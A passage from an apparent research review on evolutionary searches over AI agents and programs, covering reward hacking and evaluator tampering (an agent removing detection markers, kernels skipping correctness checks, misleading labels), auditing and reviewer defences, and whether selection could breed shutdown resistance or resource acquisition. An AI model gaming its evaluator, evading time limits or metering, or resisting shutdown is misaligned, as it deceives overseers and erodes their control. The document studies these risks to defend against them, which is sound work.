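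Selection contributed less than it may seem. Agent 114 would have stayed in the archive even with a score of zero, and its perfect score may have prevented it from leaving descendants, since the usual rule for choosing parents excludes agents with perfect scores. Before the edit, selection could have helped by choosing agent 114's parent, a direct child of the starting agent, over other agents in the archive. After the edit, agent 114 ranked first, so anyone who took the best agent from the run without reading its code would have taken the one that cheated.

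The lineage can therefore show which edit removed the markers and whether the score rose with it. Showing that selection made such edits more common would require a neutral control and several runs, but there was only one run, with one fully described case. Unevolved models also exploit tests readily, as MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) documents, so the editing model may have made this edit even without selection. The case shows that an evolved agent can game its evaluator, but the behaviour is at least as likely to have come from the editing model as from selection.

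### When only the solutions evolve

Searches that evolve solutions rather than agents take far fewer resources to repeat, so they provide better counts of exploits. A language model rewrites a program or a prompt and a scorer ranks the results, while the agent doing the work stays the same. An exploit found this way belongs to one solution, and the agent doesn't carry it over to its next task.

The best-known example came from Sakana AI, the company behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. In early 2025, it announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that evolved kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and claimed that they ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the search had found a memory exploit in the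 evaluation code, which in a number of cases let it avoid the check for correct answers, so a kernel could score well on speed without being correct.

The company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows kernels that pass the checks of KernelBench, a common benchmark, with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter benchmark. The original archive of about 30,000 kernels remained in use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used it for comparison on 59 problems, selecting for each the fastest supposedly correct kernel that passed a review for gaming.

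*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* gives the clearest measurement of how far an exploit can spread. It covers five tasks, with three search methods and 40 runs of each method per task. GPT-5 mini wrote the programs, and each run lasted 200 iterations. The researchers then checked whether the best program from each run had done its job:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
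|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data between sites | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data between sites | Understated price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving requests to language models | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Two geometry problems | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 each |

Only three scheduling runs ended with the exploit, but in the worst of them, the 69 best programs, more than a third of all candidates, used it. An exploit can thus be rare across searches and still dominate a search in which it appears. Without the invalid programs, one method's advantage over independent sampling on this task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02, so the exploit accounted for nearly all of the apparent advantage.

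With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, all 118 winning schedules placed every transaction. The difference of three cases against none could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.25), so it isn't strong evidence that the model was responsible.

If the evaluator is itself a trained model, a search can also find text that misleads it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two searches where this happened. Both kept an archive with a separate place for each category of result. One search evolved programming puzzles, and a language model labelled the skills each puzzle required. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the generating model started adding comments that listed skills the code didn't use. The labeller included those skills in its labels, so the archive seemed to fill with varied puzzles when most were simple code with false labels. The other search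 looked for prompts that would make a chatbot respond unsafely. Some prompts were so unusual that they confused the safety classifier as well, and it marked harmless replies as unsafe, which filled the archive with attacks that didn't work.

Neither account gives a rate, but such exploits do not seem rare. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with the evolutionary coding system AlphaEvolve, calls reward hacks a frequent failure pattern. One user reported a program that created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

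*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gives much higher figures, but it uses a broader measure, counting every case in which repeated optimisation raised the visible score without improving performance on hidden tasks. This happened in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of difficult optimisation problems from programming contests. The rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, so the visible score became less trustworthy as optimisation continued. Part of this is probably overfitting, where a program becomes specialised to the visible tests without exploiting any flaw in them. Despite the title, the agents were improving code for other tasks, not their own scaffolds.

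### Counting in evolved agents

Comparable counts for evolving agents are scarce, and the two largest studies point in different directions.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, to examine the published edits from several systems. The model flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds, 73.6% of Hyperagents' and 18.3% of AFlow's. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final best agents still contained an average of 3.5 flagged changes, and Hyperagents' contained 5.2. Some of these changes dated from the first ten rounds.

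These numbers are far higher than Sakana AI's reviews would suggest, partly because "tampering" has a broad meaning here. It includes incomplete records, results attributed to the wrong version and skipped procedures, regardless of an edit's purpose or whether the variant benefited, so even a careless change to a log counts. Only some of these findings would be evaluator manipulation as this report defines it, and the published rates don't show how many.

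The auditor also makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested it on real code changes in which another model had planted tampering edits, along with harmless counterparts in the same places. Luna located 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If errors are independent, a change containing ten such harmless edits would trigger at least one false alarm about 48% of the time. The true figure should be lower, because ordinary edits probably look less suspicious than counterparts designed to resemble tampering. False alarms could still account for a noticeable part of the rates.

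Flagged edits can persist without selection favouring them, because children also inherit flaws that don't raise the score. Luna found an average of 1.18 problems per round in the Darwin Gödel Machine, so three average rounds would produce the 3.5 found in a final best agent. If the winning lineages contain many more than three edits, they carry fewer flagged edits than expected without selection. Comparing them with losing lineages of equal length would be more informative than counting flagged edits in the winning lineages alone.

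In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that cheating declined in AIDE², a system built by their company, Weco AI, in which an agent for machine-learning research rewrites its own scaffold. Each agent sees a public score for the solutions it is working on, but the search keeps a new agent only if its finished solutions do better on hidden data. Every agent gets the same budget. In an eight-day run, the search produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

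The researchers then tested the agents on writing GPU kernels, a task that had played no part in selection. They counted a case as reward hacking when a speed-up in an isolated test did not also speed up the training of a real neural network. The starting agent did this in 55% of 38 cases and the final agent in 32%, compared with 39% for an agent the company's engineers had developed over two years.

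The decline is encouraging, but it comes from one lineage. The percentages correspond to about 21 and 12 cases, and if we treat the cases as independent, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.06. The study doesn't identify which rewrites caused the decline. One candidate is a sentence the search added to the prompts, which reminded the model that its score would depend on hidden data and to prefer general solutions.

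The evolved agent also added a patch that stopped one task's hidden scoring script from crashing on every test case when a single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues stress that this repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair seems legitimate, but it probably also raised the agent's score. An agent whose edits can repair a hidden scorer may also be able to damage it, so the agent and the scorer were less separate than the design intended.

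### Protecting the evaluator

Keeping the evaluator outside the code that evolves does not always prevent manipulation. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this, but agent 114 still defeated the detector because the detector relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote. Recording tool calls in the environment that executes them would be safer, because no edit to the agent could change the record.

The software also has to enforce the boundary between editable and locked code. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that determine which stored data a language model discards when memory runs short. The search tool marked part of each program as editable, but it didn't block edits elsewhere, and the default prompt didn't mention the markings. One of two exploits in the project changed code that was supposed to be locked. In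 both, the evolved rule kept all the data instead of staying within the memory limit, and the evaluator didn't detect this. The researchers fixed the problem by having the evaluator check that the amount kept matched the limit.

Simple checks of this kind have the best evidence. In the five-task comparison, both geometry scorers validated the output themselves, and none of their 240 runs ended with an invalid winner. But such checks need a clear definition of a valid answer, which is easier to write for a packing problem than for a research agent. Limiting or changing what model-based judges had to assess also helped. Dharna and colleagues report that the puzzle search improved after its labeller saw the code without the comments, and that the search for unsafe prompts did better with a judge that compared responses than with one that scored each separately.

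Hiding the tests makes them harder for the editing model to target. Zhang and colleagues saw more cheating when the agent could read the detection functions, but give no figures. Selection can still keep an edit that defeats a hidden test by accident, and agent 114 appeared while the detector was hidden. Changing the tests can remove exploits that depend on particular inputs, but when Ofria randomised the inputs in his Avida experiment, the organisms evolved to pass some of the time.

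Reviewing each candidate before it can reproduce can keep cheating from being selected. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a search system in which a separate agent reads every program that passes the evaluation and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. Under the earlier condition for cheating to spread, $(1-d)(1+g) > 1$, if the reviewer matched Luna's detection rate of 74.9%, a cheating variant would need about four times as many offspring as an honest one to keep spreading. The agent in the earlier example would fall short, because cheating made it only 2.7 times as likely to become a parent. The review would also cost little, since Luna's search for tampering in 1,801 test changes cost about $8.

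The calculation is optimistic because the detection rate comes from edits that a model planted on request, and selection for cheats that are harder to detect should lower that rate over time. Reviews at other stages have had mixed results. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a critic that examined the scoring rule before the search caught many common loopholes, but exploits still often emerged during the run. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, asking agents to criticise their own work cut reward hacking on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some settings, but it did not help consistently on ALE-Bench and sometimes made matters worse.

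A lineage record is most useful once someone has found an exploit. Sakana AI used one to find the edit that removed the markers, and such a record can also identify every descendant that inherited an edit like that. Deleting only the winner is not enough, because the programs ranked just below it may use the same exploit, as the next 68 did in the scheduling run.

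## Would selected agents come to preserve themselves or gather resources?

Any search that copies high scorers favors agents that cheat on their tests, whoever runs the search. But self-preservation helps a design spread only if a running agent's survival affects how many copies of the design are made later, which depends on who does the copying. Resource acquisition falls between the two, because extra resources can raise a score.

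### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystems to reliably produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems such as Tierra, a simulated computer in which parasites evolved. They consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

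A search over scaffolds is normally a breeder setting. The archive stores each design where the agents can't reach it, so an agent that avoids shutdown has no more child designs than an equally good agent that stops immediately.

In an ecosystem, survival counts directly. Suppose running agents start copies of themselves at a rate $b$ per day, and people remove agents at a rate $d$. The population then grows at the rate

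$$r = b - d$$

so lowering $d$ by one percentage point helps a variant as much as raising $b$ by one. The table assumes that $b$ is 10% per day and that one variant is only half as easy to remove as the others.

| Removal rate of ordinary agents, per day | Growth rate of ordinary agents | Growth rate of the resistant variant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +8% | +9% |
| 8% | +2% | +6% |
| 16% | −6% | +2% |
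| 25% | −15% | −2.5% |

The resistant variant's advantage grows as removal gets stricter. In the third row, removal eliminates the ordinary agents and leaves the resistant ones, as an antibiotic can do with bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, generalizes from such cases that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape it. The researchers therefore want humans to have complete control over AI reproduction.

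The last row suggests this is a little too strict. Control doesn't have to be perfect if removal outpaces copying even for the most resistant variant that can arise in time. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, for example, even though it was never perfect. But it may be hard to know in advance how resistant variants can become, and Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that smallpox is the only infectious disease humans have eradicated after centuries of effort.

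### Continuing the line is not the same as refusing to stop

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder setting that, unusually, discards any new agent that can no longer edit code, so selection favours the ability to continue the lineage.

There is some evidence that this capacity improved. Zhang and colleagues report that 51.3% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the version where the starting agent made all the edits and 32.5% in the version without an archive. If each search produced 80 agents, these shares correspond to 41 and 26 agents. Fisher's exact test then gives p ≈ 0.025 if the agents are treated as independent, but agents in one run share ancestors, and the comparison seems to rest on a single run of each version. When the starting agent made all the edits, the system still selected agents that scored well, but those agents could not pass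 better editing on to the next round. In the version without an archive, agents edited themselves, but there was almost no selection. The higher rate appeared only in the full system, which had both selection and inherited editing skill.

A search that rewarded only the benchmark score would still favour agents that can reproduce, because reproducing and solving the benchmark's tasks both require the ability to edit code.

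The rule for choosing parents also weakens the advantage of producing working children, because an agent's weight falls as it has more of them. Let $q$ be the share of an agent's edits that yield a working child, $n$ the number of such children so far and $t$ the number of rounds. If the agent's score and the competition stay constant, we can collect them in a constant $k$ and write approximately

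$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \frac{kq}{1+n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1+n = \sqrt{1+2kqt}$$

An agent whose edits succeed twice as often therefore ends up with about 1.4 times as many working children in a long search, and closer to twice as many in a short one.

None of this amounts to resisting a shutdown. In this system, an agent reproduces by making a changed copy of its own program, and the search may never run the original again. An agent that reproduces well readily rewrites its code, which is nearly the opposite of protecting the code from change. An agent can resist a shutdown only when something tries to stop it, and the benchmark tasks don't include such attempts.

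An experiment could distinguish self-preservation from the capacity to continue a line of agents by giving an evolved agent an ordinary editing job that happens to remove its own editing tool. An agent with only that capacity would do the job. If evolved agents refused the job or quietly restored the tool afterwards more often than the starting agent did, that would be evidence of self-preservation.

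Some changes to the search would select more strongly for self-preservation, such as scoring an agent by its descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. For example, two agents might each solve 40% of their tasks. The cautious one makes only trivial edits, so all its children also solve 40%. The bold one breaks half its children and raises the other half to 50%. If broken children count as zero, the bold agent's children average 25%, and a search that compares averages will favour the cautious line even though the bold line contains the better agents. Selection would then favour designs that leave themselves mostly unchanged. Whether a real system has this problem depends on how it counts broken children, and scoring each line by its best member would avoid the problem.

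Another is to let agents edit the outer loop, including the rule for choosing parents, which stayed fixed in the main Hyperagents experiments. A variant that could edit that rule could gain children without a better score, for instance by adding a line of code that always puts its own branch first. Selection would also favor code that stopped later variants from deleting this line. People would have started the search, but they would no longer fully control which variants were copied.

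Running past a time limit can also raise an agent's ordinary score. Zhang and colleagues put a strict time limit on each execution. If such a limit cut off 10% of an agent's tasks, and the agent would have solved half of those with more time, a variant that evaded the limit would gain 5 percentage points. For an agent that solves 20% of its tasks, this gain would raise its weight in the draw for parents by about 60%. The search would then reward resisting a stop, but only because doing so helped the agent finish its work. If the timer runs outside the sandbox (the sealed environment in which the agent works), no edit to the agent can produce this advantage.

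### Using more and acquiring more

The clearest sign of growing resource use in evolved scaffolds comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them. The rule for choosing parents did not penalize agents for the cost of their model calls.

Using more of an allotment does not amount to acquiring resources. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes that limited time, resources and network access, so the agents had little to acquire. There is little statistical evidence of a trend even in resource use. In the market experiment with arithmetic agents, token use rose where the market paid for accuracy, but the rise was not significant compared with the neutral control.

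An obvious remedy is to deduct points for the resources agents use. This would reduce waste, but it could also create a new reason to acquire resources. When compute is unlimited and carries no penalty, an agent can use it until more stops helping, so it gains nothing by taking someone else's. Suppose the earlier agent, which succeeds on 20% of its attempts, loses 10 points for each attempt. If it has to choose the number of attempts in advance, its best choice is four, which solve 59% of tasks for a net score of 19. A variant that ran the same four attempts on a machine the search didn't meter would keep all 59 points.

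A cap has a similar effect. If the search allows only two attempts, each extra attempt the agent obtains elsewhere raises its score. Both a price and a cap therefore make acquisition worthwhile when the agent can reach more resources, so the price has to cover everything the agent can use. Metering works better at the machine or the model provider than in the agent's own logs, because the search can rewrite the code that produces the logs.

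Pricing can also make agents' work worse, as in the token market, where accuracy fell sharply. Rewarding correct answers would help, but agents under cost pressure may still drop whatever the score doesn't check. They may also write down less of their reasoning. The prompts that evolved in the token market contained instructions to be silent, and a reviewer checking such an agent's logs for misconduct would have very little to read.

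### Does domestication make self-preservation unlikely?

Boudry and Friederich use human control over reproduction as their criterion for domestication. House cats meet it only partly, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that meeting the criterion doesn't make AI safe. A weapon that an army breeds to be lethal is domesticated in this sense, as are dogs bred to be vicious. They argue more narrowly that selfishness has no general advantage while people do the selecting, because it spreads only if it serves what the selectors want.

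Müller and colleagues argue that the comparison with domesticated animals is falsely reassuring, because farmers selected cows for milk and crops for size, and neither trait helps an organism escape. Developers, by contrast, select AI for cognitive ability, which reduces the cognitive advantage that lets humans stay in control. Boudry replies that decades of selecting chess programs for playing strength have made them far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control.

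The chess example shows that a program can be skilled without having a drive to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent edits files and runs commands, which are the skills it would need to disable a shutdown script. Selection for coding ability therefore makes resistance easier to carry out if something else prompts it. Selection would also make that prompting more common if it tends to occur in higher-scoring agents, but neither side offers a measurement of this.

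They also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an openly published model or agent template, and Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of breeders with different tastes produced many kinds of dogs and crops. He thinks this variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

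That seems right for traits on which users' tastes differ. Persistence is a harder case because it can help an agent spread regardless of what its users want. An assistant that is awkward to uninstall stays in use longer, which gives other people more chances to see and copy it. A researcher who sets up company assistants and an amateur who builds game characters could both end up favouring agents that are hard to remove, even if neither wants self-preservation. But users may also avoid assistants known for this, so the effect could go either way.

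If self-preservation means a pattern of behaviour, it can arise without direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests without any selection among agents, and Tierra's parasites appeared after only about ten generations. Boudry argues that a desire for self-preservation must come from one of those two sources, and would call the models' behaviour an imitation of the stories they trained on.

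Boudry gives a more useful criterion in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*. He argues that real deception needs a feedback loop in which the deceiver's future copies depend on how well the deception works. Moths with false markings have such a loop through their genes, but a deployed chatbot does not. A scaffold in an evolutionary search has one because its score affects how many times it is copied. By this criterion, an evolved agent could deceive its evaluator in the full biological sense. But its resistance to shutdown would still be a mere appearance if the search copied its design whether or not the agent was running.

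### What breeders can't see

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". In *Reply to Boudry*, published with the letter, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding itself can go wrong. They say people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their visible behaviour, or phenotype, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures.

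Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged only what they could see, for thousands of years, without knowing about genes. He and Friederich had already accepted that AI is opaque and compared it to older plant breeding, in which a dormant gene could become active again and make a crop such as the potato poisonous.

Rare failures are a bigger problem with software than with dogs because people can install a program on thousands of machines in a week, while a dog meets far fewer people. Suppose a variant tampers with its shutdown controls once in 10,000 jobs. It has a 0.6% chance of doing so during a test of 60 jobs. After release, the same variant might do a million jobs and tamper about 100 times.

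However, this argument shows only that a breeder can miss a dangerous tendency, not that breeding favours one. Selection has almost no effect on a failure too rare to change the score, so such a failure would become common only by chance, because the model that writes the edits tends to introduce it, or because it came along with something useful.

Müller and colleagues also argue that an ecosystem may be near. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The April paper was more cautious. According to The Brighter Side of News, it said that known agents could not fully self-replicate. In their reply, Müller and colleagues write that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but that it allows a move to the ecosystem scenario.

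The last point seems right, because a breeder setting lasts only as long as the agents stay where people put them. A reader of Boudry's essay raised a related objection, citing the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox. But even if agents escape and copy themselves, selection also requires the copies to differ in heritable ways that affect which of them survive.

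Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so they are closer on policy than their exchange makes them look. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle has led to deaths by holding back nuclear power and interrupting a COVID vaccination campaign, though he grants that no benefit would justify the risk if the experts who fear the collapse of civilisation are right.

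### When does a breeding programme stop being one?

Rana and Singh think regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose asking whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop, and they list five properties to assess. Applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the list gives a fairly clear picture:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine |
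|---|---|
| Agents replicate or create new instances autonomously | No, the outer loop controls copying |
| Prompts, memory, tools or code persist from parent to child | Yes |
| Something produces variation | Yes, agents rewrite their own code |
| Something selects among variants | Yes, benchmark scores |
| Agents can reach shells, browsers, cloud services or other systems | Partly, a shell in a sandbox with limited network access |

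Every evolutionary search over scaffolds involves inheritance, variation and selection, so a regulator can't use them to judge whether people still control it. Replication and access to outside systems are more informative. A system with all five would meet the conditions for an ecosystem, even if its makers still thought of it as a breeding programme.

Rana and Singh would also set conditions for releasing powerful agents, including bans on acquiring cloud computing autonomously and on self-deployment without supervision, variants that developers can revoke, and shutdown tests that developers specify in advance and run in unfamiliar settings. The first ban separates acquiring computing from using it quite well, because an agent could still use its whole allotment on several attempts at a task.

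Despite the call for measurement, most of these conditions have yes-or-no answers. Rana and Singh don't say how many shutdown tests an agent must pass, or what rate of resistance would block its release. They do want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories and tools. With those records, a developer could run the same shutdown test on an evolved agent and its ancestors, and block its release if it resists more often than they did.

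### No demonstration from a clean start

None of the searches over scaffolds described here has been shown to produce self-preservation, or the acquisition of resources beyond an allotment, in agents that began without it. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, but the monitoring they describe covered performance and code changes and could easily miss an agent that resists shutdown only when someone tries to shut it down.

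The theory also predicts a negative result in an ordinary breeder setting, so that result is weak evidence about what would happen if survival affected copying. An experiment could vary only whether it does. In one version, the archive would store every design and make all the copies, as it does now. In the other, a design could have children only while at least one of its agents was still running in a sealed environment, from which a clean-up program regularly removed agents. Both versions would use the same base model, editing model and tasks, and each would need its own neutral control. If agents from the second version later resisted shutdown more often than both agents from the first and their own neutral controls, the difference would come from selection for survival.
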